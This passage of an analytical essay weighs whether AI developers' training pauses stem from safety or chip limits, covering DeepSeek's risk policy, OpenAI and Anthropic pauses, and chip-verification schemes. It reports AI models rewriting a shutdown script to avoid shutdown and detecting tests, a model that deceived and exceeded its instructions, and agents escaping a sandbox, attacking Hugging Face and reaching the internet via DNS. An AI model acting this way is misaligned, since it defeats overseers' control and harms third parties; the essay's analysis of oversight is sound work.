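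If a lack of chips keeps DeepSeek behind the closed leaders, it will never reach L3 and never have to apply its strictest rule, which is to withhold weights. An observer in 2027 might see DeepSeek publish every model it makes and conclude that it ignores its own policy, even though none of those models had met the condition for withholding weights. With more chips, DeepSeek could catch up, and the rule would start to limit what it publishes.

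L2 is much closer. DeepSeek has often been among the leading developers of open models, and its next large model may well be the best open model in at least one of the four areas. It would then need committee approval and tests without guardrails. But the L2 threshold also moves, partly because of Chinese competitors. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, it probably raised the level of hacking ability that DeepSeek may release as L1. Moonshot's own principle follows the closed American models, so the two companies' rules can loosen together without either company rewriting them.

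A reasonable argument for relative levels is that a model worse at hacking than one already available for download gives an attacker little that is new, so withholding it would reduce the danger very little while depriving other users of its benefits. A similar exemption appears outside China. A sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) on the website of METR, an American evaluation group, drops certain measures against the theft of a model's weights if at least one open model on the market is more capable.

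The argument works less well for a long series of releases than for a single one, because each model may add little to what is available while all of them together give many more people a dangerous ability. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, because its assessments must record both what a model adds to a risk and the cumulative effect. But only models at L2 or above must undergo the red-line analysis, the part of the policy that assesses how dangerous a model is in itself.

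### Could the policy stop a training run?

None of the reported clauses in DeepSeek's risk management policy would save training compute. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the policy's three levels as applying to models that DeepSeek has developed but not yet released, and by then the company has already used the compute to train them.

DeepSeek also promises to assess models during training. If a safety metric falls below expectations or changes abruptly, it will look for the cause and then adjust the training data, change the training method or improve how it detects problems, according to 观察者网. All of these responses allow training to continue. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability. Removing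 the ability may require more training.

The policy therefore does not set a value for S in the three-limit model, but it could still affect the size of a run indirectly. If DeepSeek expected a larger model to reach L3, and expected to earn less from it without the publicity of an open release, the run would be worth less to the company and V would fall. Keeping the weights private could also raise revenue, which would raise V.

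The policy does include one measure that applies before a model exists. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an account of the full document, DeepSeek commits to checking the sources of its pre-training data and filtering the text. Moonshot took the same kind of precaution, though DeepSeek has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the filtered material.

### What Concordia AI found in DeepSeek's model

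A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. It covers the same four areas but treats chemical and biological risks separately. Concordia AI designed the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings, and the two agreed on the fee before the work began.

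The evaluators compared the model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open model and the best closed model in all five areas, so it would have been L1 in all five under DeepSeek's policy. It could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It could also help with some laboratory problems in biology, where it beat human baselines on selected tests.

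The result that attracted the most attention came from tests in which the model found a script that would shut it down. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

That is worrying behaviour in a model that people can download and run without DeepSeek's guardrails. But Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, especially on the shutdown test and one other. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle, so the real rate could be higher or lower. The model also had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long, so the result is evidence of how it tends to behave rather than of an ability to escape control.

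Judging a model by its capabilities alone can miss risks, because a model can be less capable than its competitors and still more likely to misbehave. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean a lower risk in use. When the evaluators tried to get around the safety training of the model they tested, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points. DeepSeek's policy requires tests of a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but the reported definitions of the levels refer mainly to capability.

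Commissioning the evaluation is better evidence of concern than the policy is. DeepSeek paid for it, could not block embarrassing findings, and got headlines about a model that resists being turned off. A chip shortage gives a company no reason to do any of this. However, the number in the model's name suggests that the model dates from August 13, more than three months before the results appeared, so the results could not have influenced its release.

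### European law, Beijing and foreign opinion

The European Union's AI Act could explain part of what DeepSeek did. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the term DeepSeek uses in the title of its policy. The Act presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same duties probably apply to Moonshot.

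Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which helps companies comply with the Act, developers should assess and reduce these risks continuously. The risks it singles out are nearly the same as DeepSeek's four, except that it adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, because a company that wanted to do business in Europe would need a document much like DeepSeek's whether or not its managers were worried.

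The law does not fully explain these measures, because it leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they reduce a risk. DeepSeek chose to set new conditions on its most popular practice, publishing weights, and took its red lines from a Chinese framework. Moonshot could probably have met a European duty without changing its training data, since filtering data is only one of several accepted measures.

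Chinese rules may explain DeepSeek's ethics committee. China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research is ethically sensitive to set up a committee of at least seven people, the same minimum DeepSeek adopted. The measures do not require companies to withhold weights, and Beijing has shown little desire to slow its developers down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but gave priority to innovation and economic growth, and officials' statements in 2026 suggest the same. Informal pressure remains possible, particularly over hacking, where the state has an obvious interest.

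Moonshot had a more immediate reason to care about foreign opinion. After Kimi K3 came out, American government evaluators tested its hacking ability. NIST, the US standards agency to which they belong, reported a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in turning a weakness into a working attack. This made K3 the most capable open model in the comparison. (The score is close to the 33% on Moonshot's own test, but the two tests are different.)

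TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never managed to run its own code in 41 tasks on the engine that executes JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot was also facing accusations over its chips at the time and considering a share sale. A company in that position would want more favorable reports about its next model, even if its managers did not think hacking was a serious danger.

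Concern for reputation is hard to distinguish from caution because both usually lead a company to take the same action. They are easier to tell apart on risks that outsiders don't check. A company that cares only about its reputation will concentrate on dangers that foreign evaluators test and journalists write about, and will do only enough to earn a good headline. Moonshot published the reduction in hacking ability, but its announcement is not known to contain a similar comparison for biology. It did report that the released model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks, a figure that a company interested only in headlines might have left out.

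### Closed weights can be a business decision

Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and kept its weights private. On December 4, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A company might well publish small models and keep its largest private because it worried about misuse, or because it wanted customers to pay for its best product and used the small ones as advertising.

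Alibaba's history favours the commercial explanation. The company also kept Qwen3-Max private in 2025, before Chinese developers were publicly discussing models' hacking ability as a reason to hold back weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese developers were still unsure how to earn money from open models, since anyone can offer the same model more cheaply. Alibaba may also have had safety reasons, but its decision would look the same without them.

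DeepSeek's policy could become ambiguous in the same way. Its strictest condition applies when a model matches the leading closed models, which is also when exclusive access to it would be worth the most. If the company wanted to stop publishing its best weights for commercial reasons, it could cite the policy instead.

A company's next step can show which of the two motives it had. Because DeepSeek assigns levels by area, a model might be L3 only for cyberattacks. A company that wanted to publish it safely could remove some of the hacking ability, as Moonshot did, and try again, while one that preferred the revenue would leave the model at L3 and sell access. Knowing whether the company had spare chips to serve the model would also help.

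### Of 857 models, 31 had a published safety result

These cases are unusual in the Chinese industry. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models (1.1%) had such a result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no model-specific result.

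The nine companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. The count ended before K3.1 Pro, Concordia AI's evaluation and DeepSeek's policy appeared, so practice may have improved since. The evaluation would have added one model to the 31 but none to the nine, because it came out after the model.

The percentages probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. An average of 95 models per company must include many small models and minor variants, which are less dangerous than a flagship, and some models date from before most developers anywhere tested for these risks. Counting only the largest models since 2025 would be more informative. Still, nine results in time for launch is very few, and a company that considered its models dangerous enough to limit their training would probably have tested them for those dangers.

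The companies could reply that they test in private. SemiAnalysis allows for this, and there is evidence of unpublished results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, that found high risks in Chinese models. One round in July 2025 covered 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so an outsider counting each model's published results would have missed them.

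Companies also have reasons to keep test results private. Bad results could alarm customers or invite foreign restrictions, and detailed results could help attackers. The absence of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that a company does not test. But private tests can't reassure outsiders, and even a thorough test does not show that the company would act on a bad result.

DeepSeek's policy would make this easier to check. In it, the company promises to use the model card, the description published with each model, to list the risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. DeepSeek has taken the policy off its website, but its next model card will show whether it still follows it.

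## What evidence does a safety pause leave, and who could check it?

No Chinese developer is known to have paused a training run for safety, so the examples here are American. American developers have far more compute, which makes a chip shortage a less likely cause of their pauses. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model and twice stopped part of its training, and Anthropic postponed a pre-training run. These cases show what traces a pause can leave, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

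### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned an October debut, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal.

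OpenAI had already trained this model, so a lack of training chips cannot explain the decision, though a lack of inference chips might. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had strained its capacity. But OpenAI could have dealt with a shortage by offering the new model to a few customers or by replacing the old one with it.

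A more serious rival explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI might have dropped the model even without a wider concern about safety. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling it because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month. But Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help, which many customers would have paid for.

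### OpenAI pauses training twice

The earlier decisions were about training itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI told reporters it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking ability. It was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

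OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explains a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold to gather more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.

OpenAI adopted a written rule on safeguards 16 months before having to apply it, so the company could not have invented it to excuse a late model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause, but the rule is a little weaker, since work has to stop only if the safeguards are missing.

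METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. Companies act on these conditions much less often than they adopt them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra's delay might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

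The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent working on a search task without permission to use the internet sent questions to a public chatbot. It did this through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours.

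OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having testers attack the system again. OpenAI returned to the subject on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release.

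Outsiders could not have found either pause by estimating training compute. If a developer's compute triples every year, a two-week delay makes its largest run at any given time about 4% smaller (1 − 3^(−14/365)). The delay to the largest planned run may have had a larger effect, but OpenAI published neither the run's size nor its original date.

The company evidently had enough chips for the work it interrupted, since that work was already running. It may not have had enough for the largest planned run, because a company can plan a run before all the chips arrive. The August statement also does not specify how the chips were used during the pause, apart from smaller training runs and evaluations.

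Safety measures can make chips scarcer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. If a developer with a fixed number of chips adopted the same system, it would have about a sixth less compute for that work (1 − 1/1.2). An outsider might then see both caution and a scarcity that the caution partly caused.

### Anthropic postpones a pre-training run

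刘 reported on December 4 that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for better safeguards. This is the least well documented of the three cases but the most relevant to the question about Chinese developers, because pre-training normally accounts for much of a model's training compute.

第一财经's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), a Chinese report from late November, cites an Anthropic spokesperson who confirmed that the company had recently delayed pre-training to strengthen security. The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal does not guarantee safety. A model can escape or be stolen before release, which is a good reason to postpone training rather than only withhold the result. Neither the report nor the spokesperson's statement identifies the model, the missing safeguard or the chips set aside for the run.

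A two-month slip is well within the range of ordinary delays, which happen when chips arrive late, engineers find faults in the data, or experiments fail. If the size of Anthropic's largest run triples each year, the postponement would make that run about 17% smaller than it would otherwise have been at the same date, a difference too small for outside estimates to detect.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's training pauses | Anthropic's next model |
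|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stopped | Release of a finished model | Part of its reinforcement learning, then training and evaluation of its top models | The start of pre-training |
| Model named | Yes | Astra in August | No |
| Earlier schedule | October debut | A largest run, without a public date | November start |
| Failed test or missing safeguard | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Possible Critical hacking ability, then a gap in network controls | Safeguards, not specified |
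| Usable chips | Training finished, inference capacity strained | Yes for the interrupted work, uncertain for the largest run | Not known |
| Strongest rival explanation | A poor product | Repairs that any company would need after such incidents | Ordinary delay |

### Are the American explanations more believable than Chinese ones?

Chinese founders who blame chips and American executives who cite safety may both be serving their own interests. 第一财经 notes that some members of the public regard warnings about dangerously powerful models as boasting. That criticism has some merit in Astra's case. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on September 3, less than four weeks after disclosing the slowdown, and advertised it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. The warning therefore did OpenAI little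 harm on that model and may have helped sell it. Liu reports that Sam Altman expected the pause to affect more distant releases.

Marketing is a poor explanation for the other OpenAI decisions, because few customers would be impressed to hear that a new model deceives its users. The September escape was even more awkward because it came a month after OpenAI had announced better controls.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the same day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases* calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Large companies could afford to produce this documentation more easily than small ones, as Chinese critics have said of other American proposals. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had discussed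 a coordinated pause with rival laboratories. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so it benefits if its rivals have to slow down too. But this motive explains a call for common rules better than it explains pausing before any rival has agreed.

Money could also have played a part. Liu cites foreign press reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. A company with such losses might welcome a respectable reason to put off an expensive run. If a Chinese start-up with these finances postponed its largest run, an observer would suspect that V, the largest run worth paying for, had fallen, and it is fair to suspect the same of OpenAI.

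The OpenAI cases are stronger because outsiders could examine the incidents behind them. Hugging Face was the victim of the first, and 日本時事新聞 reports that METR and Redwood Research, another American research organisation, published their own reports on it. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. This is good evidence that OpenAI had something to fix, but it does not confirm which runs the company stopped or for how long. No comparable outside evidence supports Anthropic's postponement.

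### Four records of a Chinese pause

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to start training a model on March 1, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At 30% utilisation, the run would take about 90 days. It does not start, and the company later says this was for safety reasons. Four records would help an outsider judge that explanation.

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
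|---|---|---|---|
| A dated plan with a budget | The company thought the run worth its cost | Managers, the board, investors | Companies often plan more than they expect to do |
| A reservation for 30,000 working chips | The run was possible | The cluster's operator | The chips may be too slow or too poorly connected |
| A safety decision made before March 1 | The company had a safety reason before the run was late | The safety team or ethics committee | Managers may already have known about another problem |
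| A log of what the chips did from March 1 | Whether other work displaced the run | The cluster's operator | A cautious company also puts free chips to use |

The order of events matters as much as the documents. If the safety team reported a dangerous test result on February 20, the committee cancelled the run on February 25, and the chips went to customers on March 3, caution is a good explanation. If customers got the chips on February 10 instead, the committee was probably approving a decision that managers had already made for business reasons.

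The timing of the restart is also evidence. A run that resumes once engineers have finished a missing safeguard fits the safety explanation, while one that resumes the week after a large chip delivery suggests that the company had been waiting for hardware. OpenAI's September pause is informative because the company stated its condition for resuming in advance.

A company could prove that a plan existed by a certain date without publishing its contents. It would compute a hash of the document, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single word, and publish only the hash. Later it could show the document to an inspector, who would recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that managers intended to follow it. A dishonest company could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the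 most convenient one, so inspectors would need to see the plan behind every hash.

### What reports and accounts disclose

Technical reports are the easiest evidence to obtain. DeepSeek published the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3, which let outsiders check its training compute and utilisation. But developers write these reports about finished models, so a cancelled run normally produces no report. A developer that did mention a cancelled run would be choosing what to disclose.

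Companies that sell shares to the public have less choice about what they disclose. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies listing there must describe in a prospectus the main risks to their business and how they intend to use the money they raise, and once listed they must publish results at least twice a year. An investor who read that a company had raised money for a particular training run could later ask why the run had not taken place.

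A company's accounts can also put a rough ceiling on its training compute. Suppose a company reports spending $150 million in a year on rented computing for research. If each H100-class chip costs $2 an hour, that buys 75 million chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. This total has to cover every experiment and failed run as well as the final run. If the final run took a fifth of it, that run used at most about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

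Annual or half-yearly spending totals are too coarse to show most pauses. A company with a fixed rental contract pays the same amount whether its chips are training, serving customers or idle. If it owns the chips, their cost appears as depreciation over several years. A sudden fall in rented computing would be easier to notice, but a company short of money would show the same fall.

### What the European Union could ask

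The EU AI Act gives officials better information than investors have. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers have to allocate compute before a large run begins, so a company planning the run described above would know well in advance. If it filed a notice but no model followed, the Commission would have a dated record of the abandoned plan.

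The Act also requires technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the training time. Companies provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. The public learns much less. The Commission must publish a list of models that present systemic risks, but the list shows at most that a model is above the threshold, not whether its training took 2 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

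The European AI Office might have no right to a Chinese developer's records if the developer trained a model only for customers at home, or cancelled it before offering it to anyone. Companies also decide how to organise their regulatory compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses legal compute thresholds to determine which models it covers, but the company's older Preparedness Framework, the basis for the August pause, does not depend on them. An official who monitored only compute could miss a pause triggered by a test result.

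### What satellites, power records and employees can show

Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images, as they did for Huawei's Horinger site by counting cooling equipment. Thermal images may also show whether that equipment is running. Neither kind of image can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Power records are somewhat more informative. A large training run tends to draw steady power day and night, with brief drops when all the chips stop together to save their work or recover from a fault. Power use for inference usually rises and falls with user demand over the day. A change from the first pattern to the second in early March would suggest that the developer in the example had moved its chips from training to inference. But many smaller experiments can look like one large run, and batteries can smooth the load. State-owned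 grid companies deliver most of China's electricity, so a foreign observer would need the government's cooperation to see the hourly figures.

Employees know things that the images and power records don't show. 第一财经 describes a press report citing more than 20 people with inside knowledge of Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees were no longer sure that the companies could safely offer their unreleased models to the public. The reports about Z.ai's and Moonshot's late models also came from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

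An engineer may know that a training run stopped without knowing why, and a manager who does know why may want to protect the company or hurt a rival inside it. Independent accounts from people on different teams would be stronger evidence than one person's account, especially if they agreed on dates. Chinese employees who pass internal documents to foreigners could face prosecution for revealing trade secrets or state secrets, so a lack of leaks is weak evidence that no pause happened.

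### Checking a training run from inside the data centre

The most detailed records are in the cluster itself. Its scheduling software logs which job ran on which chips, when it started and who cancelled it. Since the operator could edit these logs before an inspection, researchers have looked for ways to make the record hard to falsify. Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to a language model, and the aim is to detect training runs that break an agreed rule. The method works roughly as follows:

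1. Governments keep a register of advanced AI chips and their owners, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Low-level software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and stores a fingerprint of them, which does not reveal the model.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
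4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their stored fingerprints and ask the developer which run each one came from.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat short stretches of that run. They check that one intermediate version really leads to the next and that the fingerprints match.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. A random sample of 300 chips has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all 10,000. This assumes that every chip in the secret run stored at least one snapshot and that the developer cannot steer inspectors away from those chips.

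For the developer in the earlier example, inspectors would use the method to confirm that the 30,000 chips existed and were not used for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the spring. That would settle whether the chips were available, which public statements cannot do.

The proposal has several weaknesses. Older chips lack the necessary software, and an owner with physical access might disable it or feed it false data. A register would miss smuggled chips, which may account for much of the advanced computing power in China. Repeating a stretch of training rarely produces exactly the same results, because chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Inspectors would therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheating developer could exploit. Beijing would also have to accept the software on Huawei's chips, and Washington on Nvidia's, although each suspects the other of hiding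 functions in hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing such problems by combining six largely independent methods, so that if one fails, another may still detect a violation. The methods include security features in the chips, external devices that monitor the chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But the paper finds that much of the technology still has to be built and tested against determined attackers.

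Companies already have some of the internal controls that inspectors could use. OpenAI has a central system that can stop its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞. A tamper-proof record of every such instruction would show when a pause began and ended. A safety and security committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. The April 2025 framework lets the company's leaders reject its internal safety group's advice. Minutes showing that the leaders had accepted advice to stop, against the product team's wishes, would be among the best available evidence of motive.

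Verification of the kind Shavit describes can establish that a developer had the chips and did not use them for a larger run, which makes R smaller than K in the three-limit model. It cannot show which of the other two limits was lower, V or S (the largest run the developer considered safe). An inspector would need the budget and the safety committee's minutes to determine that, and a developer is unlikely to give either to a foreign government unless an agreement requires the other side to do the same.
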